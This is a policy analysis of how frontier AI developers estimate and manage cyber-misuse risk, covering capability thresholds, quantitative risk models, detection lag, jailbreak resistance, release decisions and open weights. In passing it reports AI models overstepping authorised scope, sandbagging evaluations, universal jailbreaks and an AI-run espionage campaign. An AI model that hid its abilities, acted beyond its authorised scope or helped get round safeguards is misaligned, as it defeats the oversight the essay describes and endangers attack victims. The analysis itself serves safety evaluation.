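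Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour attacks half the time, and that the length of attack models can complete half the time doubles every 4.7 months, the rate AISI has estimated for cyber tasks. If the developer tests every three months, that length will grow by a factor of about 1.6 between tests, so the developer would have to act when a test measures 26 hours. If the tests might also measure only half the length the model can actually complete, the developer would have to act at 13 hours.

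An early-warning threshold puts such a margin into practice. A model that reaches it may be close to the dangerous level but has not been shown to be dangerous, so the developer should test it more thoroughly or prepare safeguards. OpenAI's canary thresholds and Google DeepMind's early-warning levels serve this purpose.

OpenAI treats a model as past a threshold when the company cannot rule out that the model has crossed it, and it cites this practice as an example of a safety margin. The document that describes the practice is also OpenAI's public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It does not specify the margin's size, so readers cannot check whether OpenAI allows enough for uncertainty.

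The 2025 framework is more specific about sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes it or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it. The upper estimate is sensible in principle, but it is hard to calculate if the developer cannot tell how much the model is holding back.

OpenAI also implicitly uses different standards of proof at different stages. It tests any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, and starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross one. For the classification, it relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and names no probability. Requiring more proof for safeguards than for testing is reasonable, because testing usually costs less. The classification standard is the weak point because it matters most and is the least definite.

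Anthropic has more clearly separated the decision to add safeguards from the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, although it was not sure that the model had reached the threshold for them. In its later policy, it accepts that tests may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that a developer may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity". In 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons but still added protections against that danger.

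Anthropic's approach keeps the label accurate, because "not crossed" still means that the evidence falls short, but it leaves the extra protections to the company's discretion. When OpenAI treats a model as High, its framework requires safeguards, but readers can no longer tell from the label whether the model has the ability or only might have it. An early-warning level with safeguards specified in advance would avoid both problems.

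The industry has not agreed on how much evidence is enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends combining several evaluations because a single one will rarely be conclusive, but it does not specify which combination would be. It also acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help to an attacker.

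Companies define their thresholds differently, which makes a shared standard harder to apply. One of Meta's thresholds concerns the automated takeover of a fully updated corporate network that uses multi-factor login. One of Microsoft's concerns how much a model helps a person with little or moderate skill carry out a destructive attack. AISI's tests on its Zero Energy network are directly relevant to Meta's threshold but only indirectly to Microsoft's, because the models worked alone. Google DeepMind's first cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so applying it requires estimating the likelihood of harm as well as the model's ability.

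### Whether weak testing makes everything impossible to rule out

Critics of precautionary classification can argue that a developer with poor tests would have to treat every model as dangerous, because it could not rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them. The label would then stop distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones.

An evaluator who uses a cut-off such as 5% can rule out an ability without disproving it, so this problem is less serious than it would be if "not ruled out" meant "conceivable". Developers already rule out abilities without proof. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber but ruled out High for AI self-improvement in the same report, and it had placed the model's two predecessors below High for cyber.

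Developers must also pay for safeguards until they can show that the safeguards are unnecessary, partly to give them a good reason to improve their tests. Under a demonstration standard, they would benefit from tests that miss dangerous capabilities.

The objection becomes stronger as models improve. Painter warns that arguments from inability are getting harder to make because models soon master even tasks that take people a full working day. He expects developers to rely more on controls, such as monitoring, than on claims that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and requires a safety review before each new stage of a model's development. If every new model is presumably past the threshold, safety depends less on the classification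 than before and more on the quality of the safeguards.

### The cost to defenders

Security teams find and fix flaws with the same abilities that attackers use. If a developer restricts a model that was never dangerous, defenders lose a useful tool and gain nothing in return. Flaws that defenders would have found may stay open to attackers who have other tools.

These losses belong in C. If they raised C from a twentieth of L to a fifth, the cut-off would rise from 5% to 20%. A developer that counts only its own engineering costs and lost sales will therefore apply precaution too readily.

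How much defenders lose, though, depends on the safeguards rather than the label. With GPT-5.3-Codex, logged-in users kept monitored access to the advanced cyber abilities by default. OpenAI required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. This was probably a modest burden for most defenders.

The objection is stronger for Astra. OpenAI first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and expected its safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. It warned that its monitors might also stop legitimate tasks unrelated to security, especially long ones. A higher threshold can justify more disruption to legitimate work, but OpenAI should measure how much defensive work it blocks, because otherwise neither the company nor its critics can tell whether the precaution was worth it.

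### Developers as judges of their own models

OpenAI designs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides which capability level a model has reached. Its leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The 2025 framework provides for outside evaluations only when OpenAI considers them warranted and they are available and feasible. A company with billions of dollars at stake may in good faith interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour.

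Painter points out that a safety report may describe a few tests that a model failed and leave readers with the impression that these failures establish the limit of the model's ability. To support that claim, the developer would have to give the model harder and harder tasks until it began to fail, and explain why those failures rule the danger out. He wants technically skilled outsiders to review such arguments, because publishing the results achieves little if nobody examines them.

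OpenAI can point out that it has published evidence against its own conclusions. Its report on GPT-5.3-Codex includes Irregular's finding that the model solved none of the long scenarios, even though that finding made the High classification look less certain. Employees can also request a summary of the results and report violations of the framework. These measures help, but an employee who raises a concern is still appealing to the company that made the decision.

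A developer could make its judgement easier to check by publishing, before the final tests, its probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and updating it afterwards. Outsiders could learn little from one such estimate, but if the developer gave ten models a 10% chance each and five later turned out to have crossed, they would have strong evidence that it was underestimating the danger.

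### Thresholds that change as models reach them

Words such as "many" and "hardened" let a company reinterpret a threshold when a strict reading would delay a profitable release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it does not specify a level of assurance. The critique also raises concerns about the cyber thresholds in particular.

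The timing of OpenAI's latest revision adds to the worry. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the revision was still under way, eleven days after OpenAI said Astra might be at that level.

A company may have good reasons to revise thresholds that it mostly wrote in 2023. So far, OpenAI has also chosen the higher classification when it published doubts about a model's cyber ability, first for GPT-5.3-Codex and then for Astra. But it announced both classifications together with a judgement that the safeguards were good enough for release, so neither shows how it would classify a model if the higher classification alone would prevent a launch. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that it will accept a commercial loss,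 although it concerned OpenAI's safety standards more broadly.

Competition can also lower the safeguards without changing the threshold. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than its competitor. The exception has some logic, since restricting one model prevents less harm when attackers can use another, but it also lets the least careful developer influence the safeguards that others use.

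OpenAI has proposed common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal would set capability limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret than one that uses a word like "many". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because the figures come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

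A simpler protection is for any developer that revises its framework to classify each new model under both the old and new definitions for a year and publish both results. If a model is Critical under the old definitions but only High under the new ones, the developer would have to explain which change in wording made the difference and how the model's danger compares with what the old definitions implied.

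## Estimating cyber risk as a probability of harm

A capability threshold gives a yes-or-no answer about a model. The alternative is to estimate how much more harm attackers would do in a year with the model than without it, and to report the uncertainty in that estimate. A developer needs such an estimate anyway to weigh the cost of safeguards against the expected loss without them.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how to estimate risk as a probability of harm. The goal is for evaluators to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above some level on a benchmark, they are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The paper cites aviation as a precedent, because the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative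 Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyber-attack, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state.

### Four factors

For each kind of attack, Murray and colleagues calculate

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first use incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate a baseline in which attackers have no useful AI. They then re-estimate each factor for attackers with an AI system of a given ability. The ratio of the second result to the baseline is the uplift, the amount by which AI multiplies the expected damage.

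Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods that lists 14 tactics, such as getting initial access or moving between machines. For each scenario, they pick the tactics whose failure would end the attack and estimate the chance of success at each one, given success at the one before. Multiplying these chances means that small gains at each stage compound. If an attack has five stages and each works 60% of the time, the whole attack works 8% of the time. If AI raises each stage to 75%, the whole attack works 24% of the time.

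An AI system that let each group attempt three times as many attacks, without making any attack more likely to succeed, would increase the expected damage as much as one that tripled each attack's chance of success. A test of whether a model can break into hardened targets would miss the danger from additional attempts.

### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts give estimates separately, compare their reasoning, and then give estimates again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for such a study, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on one scenario, in which a ransomware group of about ten people with roughly $1 million attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application.

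To link benchmark results to the factors, the questions asked experts to suppose that an AI system could solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one, and then to estimate a factor, such as how many groups would carry out such attacks. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert made 50 estimates in each of the two rounds, one for every combination of ten factors and five levels of ability. Forecasters with strong track records led a discussion between the rounds.

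The experts disagreed much more about quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) than about chances of success, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. But the experts also disagreed about how ransomware works. Some thought AI would bring in new groups by removing technical barriers. Others replied that the main barrier is joining an established criminal brand, because victims are less likely to take an unknown group seriously and the ransomware operation LockBit asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

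The experts' estimates of the chances of success differed especially on whether the attackers would get paid. Several experts found it hard to infer anything about ransom negotiation from a hacking benchmark. Estimates of the chance of moving through the victim's network also varied widely, partly because an attacker can do this by exploiting flaws or by deceiving staff, and AI might help with one much sooner than the other.

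Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked it. With only nine experts, one such mistake can noticeably change the average.

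### Estimates simulated by a language model

The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of uplift. Murray and colleagues instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

They tested this method on the ransomware scenario. The simulated estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. In the full calculation, the human experts' estimate of uplift was in places more than ten times the simulated one, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

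The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly because five descriptions given to the same language model do not produce five independent opinions. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the prompt said it could solve all the easier ones too.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the calculated expected damage. It decreased it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also point out that the simulated experts often replaced baseline ranges that had long upper tails with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, so at least part of the decrease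 is an artefact of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

### How uncertainty multiplies

A made-up example shows how much the spread of the estimates matters. Suppose 100 groups each carry out two successful attacks a year, and each attack causes $500,000 in damage. The central estimate of annual damage is then $100 million. Suppose also that, for each of the three factors, there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate.

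If the errors are independent and log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), some will partly cancel. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, in either direction. If all three errors move together, nothing cancels, and the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

| Errors in the three factors | 90% range for annual damage | Average annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $15 million to $670 million | $195 million |
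| Moving together | $3.7 million to $2.7 billion | $740 million |

The average is well above the central estimate of $100 million because the high values are much further from that estimate than the low ones. A developer deciding on safeguards needs the average, so it cannot just multiply three best guesses. It also has to know how the errors are related, because in this example that relationship changes the average almost fourfold.

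Errors in the factors could easily be correlated. An expert who overrates AI will probably overestimate both the number of attackers and their chance of success. Murray and colleagues allow for this in their Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the factors and multiplies them. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, so an alarmed expert's high estimates stay together. This method does not account for mistakes that all nine experts share.

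Uplift is often less uncertain than total damage. If an expert misestimates the cost of a typical attack by the same factor of 3 with and without AI, the error cancels when one total is divided by the other. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using their exact figures for decisions and see more value in comparisons, such as those that help show which defences to strengthen first.

### Updating a Bayesian network

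The ransomware calculation is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows between uncertain quantities (nodes) show which ones directly influence others. Each node has a table or formula that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to fix the thresholds that AI companies use now.

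Jackson and colleagues object to the vague wording of many thresholds and to yes-or-no cut-offs, which don't show how close a model is to crossing them. Companies also tend to compare a new model with existing AI instead of with attackers who have no AI. If each model added 20% to the harm possible with its predecessor, five generations would multiply the harm by about 2.5, though no single step might seem alarming. Jackson and colleagues also think companies pay too much attention to novel attacks and too little to common ones, such as phishing, that AI could make cheaper. A few thresholds are numerical. Magic, an AI coding company, uses a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity on key tasks, a threshold the company later dropped.

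The paper's own network, which covers phishing, is only a sketch without worked probabilities, so the numbers below are invented. The network has four nodes: whether a model can carry out a certain kind of intrusion, whether it passes a test of that ability, whether defenders usually react in time, and whether a serious attack of this kind happens within a year. The evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the model has the ability and a 60% probability that defenders react in time. The last node has this table:

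| Chance of a serious attack within a year | Defenders react in time | Defenders react too late |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the ability | 5% | 20% |
| Model lacks the ability | 1% | 4% |

Averaging over the two states of the defenders gives an 11% chance of a serious attack if the model has the ability and 2.2% if it does not. The overall chance before the test is therefore 0.3 × 11% + 0.7 × 2.2%, or about 4.8%.

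Suppose that 80% of models with the ability pass the test, and that 10% of models without it also pass, by using a shortcut or a memorised answer. Out of 1,000 models that each have a 30% chance of having the ability, about 240 would have it and pass, and about 70 would pass without it. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability therefore rises from 30% to 240/310, or 77%, and the chance of a serious attack rises to about 9%. If it fails, the same calculation puts the chance of a serious attack at about 3%.

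The evaluator can then vary the assumptions to see which ones matter. If 30% of models without the ability could pass, the chance of an attack after a pass would be 6.9% instead of 9%, so checking the transcript for shortcuts is worth some effort. If better monitoring raised the chance that defenders react in time from 60% to 90%, the chance of an attack after a pass would fall from 9% to 5.3%. The evaluator can also use the network to reason from an attack back to the model's ability. If a serious attack occurred before anyone had tested the model, the probability that the model has the ability would rise from 30% to 68%.

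Such a network can also represent a weakness that several tests share. If the same leaked solutions apply to two benchmarks, the evaluator can add the leak as a node that points to both results, so that passing the second benchmark adds less evidence than passing the first.

### How far detection lags behind ability

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) examines the possible delay between an AI system's true ability passing a threshold and a test revealing it. A risk estimate can easily omit this delay. The paper's model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative.

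They place dangerous abilities on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that a model never passes a test above its true level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which a test has detected the ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. At each level, the tests have a sensitivity, *k*, which is higher where testing is more thorough. If *k* is constant and true ability has moved a distance *d* past the threshold, the chance that the evaluator has still not noticed is

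e^(−*kd*)

When ability is one unit past the threshold, that chance is 14% with a sensitivity of 2 and 61% with a sensitivity of 0.5.

Bova and colleagues compare two such evaluators, with the threshold at 5 and ability rising by one unit per period. They show the sensitivities in a chart, but values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. They then suppose the evaluators have few tests for abilities above level 6, so sensitivity there falls to 0.1.

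| Tests above level 6 | Sensitive tests: average lag | Sensitive tests: crossing never noticed | Weak tests: average lag | Weak tests: crossing never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as below it | 0.5 periods | Almost 0% | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| Very few | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% | 1.27 periods | 40% |

The average lag is slightly shorter in the second row only because it excludes crossings that nobody ever notices. An evaluator that reported only how quickly it caught past crossings could therefore appear to improve even though its testing had become worse.

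If one unit were one of AISI's 4.7-month doublings in task length, a lag of 0.5 periods would be a little over two months and a lag of 1.5 periods would be about seven months. AISI's shortage of long tasks resembles the second row of the table.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. An evaluator who tests only up to the threshold may not notice when a system crosses it, while one who tests only far above it will not see the danger approaching and may have no safeguards ready. They do not calculate the best split, which would depend on how fast capabilities are improving and what each test costs. They also place all dangers on a single scale and assume that tests never give false alarms, although shortcuts and contamination regularly produce them.

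The lag matters for the ransomware calculation because Murray and colleagues enter the AI system's benchmark level as if it were certain. Their network could instead take a range of possible levels, which would let an evaluator account for the lag, the small number of runs and the chance of poor elicitation.

### Explicit assumptions and false precision

The best argument for these risk models is that they let people see exactly where they disagree. Two experts who argue about whether an AI system gives attackers "significant" help may never discover why they differ. If one expects 200 ransomware groups and the other 600, they can discuss criminal recruitment and look for data on it. Numbers also let people compare the risk of AI-assisted phishing with that of sabotage at a power company, or judge when a developer should pay for one more test before building another safeguard.

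The main argument against the models is that most of their inputs are opinions. Murray and colleagues had little data even for the baseline, because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. The link between benchmark scores and real attacks is weaker still. In the calculation, the AI of October 2025 gives the largest uplift in amateur phishing, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, so the scores give the simulated experts little evidence about the skill that matters most in phishing.

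Setting the benchmark level also takes judgment. BountyBench has no reliable order of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues used a language model to help rank its tasks. The best AI system they knew of had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. It had actually solved two of those 14. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect, but a reader who saw only the final dollar figure would not know that it depended on this step.

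The calculation also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimate. The calculation leaves out entirely new kinds of attack, and it cannot distinguish between two models that solve every benchmark task, because it does not measure ability beyond the hardest one. Some of these gaps are easy to fill in principle. For example, if attackers had only a one-in-four chance of getting past a model's safeguards, the calculation could include that chance as an extra factor, but someone would have to estimate it.

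False precision is a reason to publish ranges and assumptions rather than avoid numbers altogether. A developer that classifies a model as High also makes a judgement about attackers, defenders and damage, usually with less visible reasoning. But a company could misuse a risk model more easily than a verbal judgement, because small changes to several inputs can greatly lower the result while each looks reasonable. If a developer lowered each of six multiplied inputs by a third, the result would fall by 91%. Outsiders therefore need the inputs and the code as well as the result. Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk is acceptable, which Jackson and colleagues consider a decision for society.

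### What validation would require

A numerical forecast is, in principle, easier to prove wrong than a verbal one. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when the yearly figures show no rise. In practice, we could not tell from total damage whether the forecast failed because AI helped attackers less than expected or because it helped defenders more.

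Jackson and colleagues suggest several ways to check a network. Experts can judge whether it matches the known course of attacks and whether it omits anything important. Evaluators can compare its output with the results of other tests. They can also give it only the information available before a known event and see whether it would have predicted that event. One such event is the 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The last check is the most demanding, but it is fair only if the network's builders did not have the event in mind.

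Rare disasters provide very little evidence for validating a risk model. Suppose one risk model puts the yearly chance of a serious attack at 3% and another puts it at 9%. A year without an attack favours the first by a ratio of only 1.07 to 1, and ten such years favour it by less than 2 to 1. By then, the AI systems that both models describe would no longer be in use.

The earlier factors are easier to check because they involve events that happen often. Researchers could give an AI system to some security professionals and not others, then compare how often each group completes a given stage of an attack on a test network. Companies that respond to intrusions could record which stages failed and whether the attackers used AI. The experts could also predict these results, which would show whose estimates deserve more weight in the next round. These methods would not work for the most capable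 states, because researchers cannot fully observe or imitate their operations. Estimates for espionage will therefore probably still depend on judgement long after those for ransomware have improved.

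## Release, restriction and reassessment while uncertainty remains

A capability level indicates how much protection a model needs, but not who may use it. The Next Web criticises OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for covering what a model can do while leaving the choice of customers to the company. Under the framework, OpenAI can release a dangerous model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. This judgement about residual risk depends on the safeguards as much as on the model.

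### Uncertain ability and uncertain safeguards

For deliberate misuse, a rough estimate is

residual risk = p × b × L

where p is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, b is the chance that attackers get past the safeguards, and L is the expected loss if the model has the ability and nothing stops them from using it.

If an evaluator puts the probability that a model has a dangerous ability (p) between 50% and 90%, and the probability that its safeguards fail (b) between 5% and 40%, the residual risk is between 2.5% and 36% of L, the loss if both are true. Uncertainty about p changes the risk by less than a factor of two, while uncertainty about b changes it by a factor of eight. Once a developer is nearly sure that the model has the ability, further capability tests change the risk estimate little. Raising p from 90% to 98% increases the risk by about 9%, but discovering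 a weakness that raises b from 5% to 20% quadruples it.

The formula leaves out harm that a model causes without a malicious user, so a developer has to estimate that harm separately. It also treats the three quantities as independent, although a more capable model probably attracts more determined attackers.

OpenAI has published some evidence about b. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success.

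That calculation covers only the model's own refusals, and the public product also has classifiers. If they stopped nine in ten of the requests that got past the model, the chance over ten attempts would fall to about 8%. But the two layers may fail together, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past a classifier. OpenAI also uses a harder test, again of the model layer only, in which automated attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget.

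In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual misuser but hardly a criminal group. Once someone shares a jailbreak, others can use it until the developer blocks it, without repeating the work of finding it.

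### What each group of customers can use

AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests, so the results are evidence about p but not b. Help Net Security reports that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Even with safeguards on, there can be more than one product to test. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security teams two levels of access. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, removes the system-level safeguards that screen requests to a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse less, for authorised offensive testing.

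Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that the general version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive requests, the same model with Daybreak Blue access completed 2.0%, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Removing the classifier screening made almost no difference on this set because Sol still refused nearly everything. The classifiers may matter more when someone has bypassed the model's refusals. An evaluator would learn very little from a safeguard test on the general version about what a thief could do with a stolen Daybreak Red account.

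For Daybreak customers, b is therefore mostly the chance that an approved user misuses an account or loses control of it. OpenAI verifies customers' identities and restricts what they may use the models for. Since September, it has also required a hardware security key for every individual account.

A model that refuses the most dangerous requests can still help an attacker. The standard version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. But it does review code and repair flaws, according to Qiaeru's personal blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). An attacker could learn about a flaw from such a review and get help with the exploit elsewhere.

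### Four release decisions

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which protects against misuse if the partners are trustworthy and their accounts are secure. According to Qiaeru, Anthropic expanded access in June to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but a Discord group had already worked out the model's web address from the company's naming conventions and a contractor's access. If that is right, the weak point was the contractor's access, which no test of the model's refusals would have revealed.

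OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 in a version that refused advanced cyber requests, and gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work. It declined to name the testers' organisations, according to Fortune (2026), and said it would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident of "the right calibration". OpenAI set no numerical threshold for this, so outsiders can't tell whether it has met the condition.

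OpenAI became stricter with GPT-6.2 Astra. In the passages that thezvi quotes from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), OpenAI says that it adjusted the model's refusals after seeing its resistance to jailbreaks get worse. It planned to offer reduced cyber refusals at launch only to the smaller group approved for Daybreak Red, and only for the work it had approved. Narrower access is a sensible response when ability has grown and one layer of protection has weakened, but it does less to protect the public version, which an attacker can use without approval.

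OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. In November, the company cited it as an example of holding a model back when more time is needed to meet its safety standards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Vetting customers does little to prevent this, because an honest customer's agent could still attack someone.

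| Model | Who could use its strongest cyber abilities | What the decision relied on | What the developer could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | Trustworthy partners with secure accounts | Each partner's access |
| GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers, with vetted defenders to follow | Refusals and classifiers for the public, vetting for the others | Access and safeguard settings |
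| GPT-6.2 Astra | Customers approved for Daybreak Red | Stricter refusals and narrower access despite weaker jailbreak resistance | Access and safeguard settings |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No outside customers | Further work before any release | The whole decision |

None of the three releases is fully reversible. A developer can close a customer's account, but it cannot recall an exploit the customer has already built. A competitor may also have trained its own model on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was the easiest to reverse, and OpenAI published the system card for a newer model seven weeks after news of the shelving. However, shelving a model does not remove the risk from its use inside the company.

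Even a very low rate of overstepping can matter when many people use a model. In November, OpenAI gave some Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, without safety instructions, the model overstepped its bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. At the 0.07% rate, a million runs would include about 700 oversteps, though most might be harmless.

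### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse requests. For those who can, b is close to 100%, and the decision depends almost entirely on p and L.

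A developer that publishes a model's weights also has to estimate p for a much longer period than one that sells access, which can revisit its decision when better tools appear. The estimate has to cover the most that anyone will ever get out of the model, including by training it further on hacking. The developer should do such training itself before release and test the result.

Open weights also benefit defenders. A hospital or a bank could examine its own systems without sending sensitive data to an AI company, and no provider could withdraw the model during an emergency.

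AISI estimates that the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. On AISI's 70 self-contained tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

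AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than self-contained tasks. A model's progress on a range also doesn't show why it got stuck. It may have lacked hacking skill or been unable to sustain a long plan. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, fits the headline estimate less well. It was five months behind on the self-contained tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of closed models. Its lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months.

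Price also narrows the gap. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 runs of the open model for the price of one run of the closed model. The extra runs help the attacker only if the open model sometimes succeeds.

AISI warns that its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag held, an open model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. The NCSC's Peter Haigh, who cites a lag of four to six months, expects one during 2027.

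A developer can give itself a little more time to change its plans by offering a model as a service before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026 with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations, so an attacker would not have needed to remove them. Eleven days is a short time for thorough testing, given that GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost two days.

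### What should reopen a decision

A company that controls access to a model can correct a mistaken release, but only if something prompts it to reassess the model. Several kinds of events should prompt a reassessment, and they affect different parts of the estimate.

| Event | What it may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger test result | p or L | AISI's results on Zero Energy |
| Better tools around the same model | p | OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra |
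| Failed safeguard | b | A jailbreak that works on the public version |
| Incident | Any of the three | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Observed misuse | b, or the number of attackers to expect | A vetted customer who attacks someone else's network |

New tools are easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same. OpenAI announced dots less than four weeks after it released Astra and added an appendix about them to Astra's system card. An agent that works continuously could attempt longer attacks than one that stops after each request, so an evaluator should repeat at least the long tests with the new tools.

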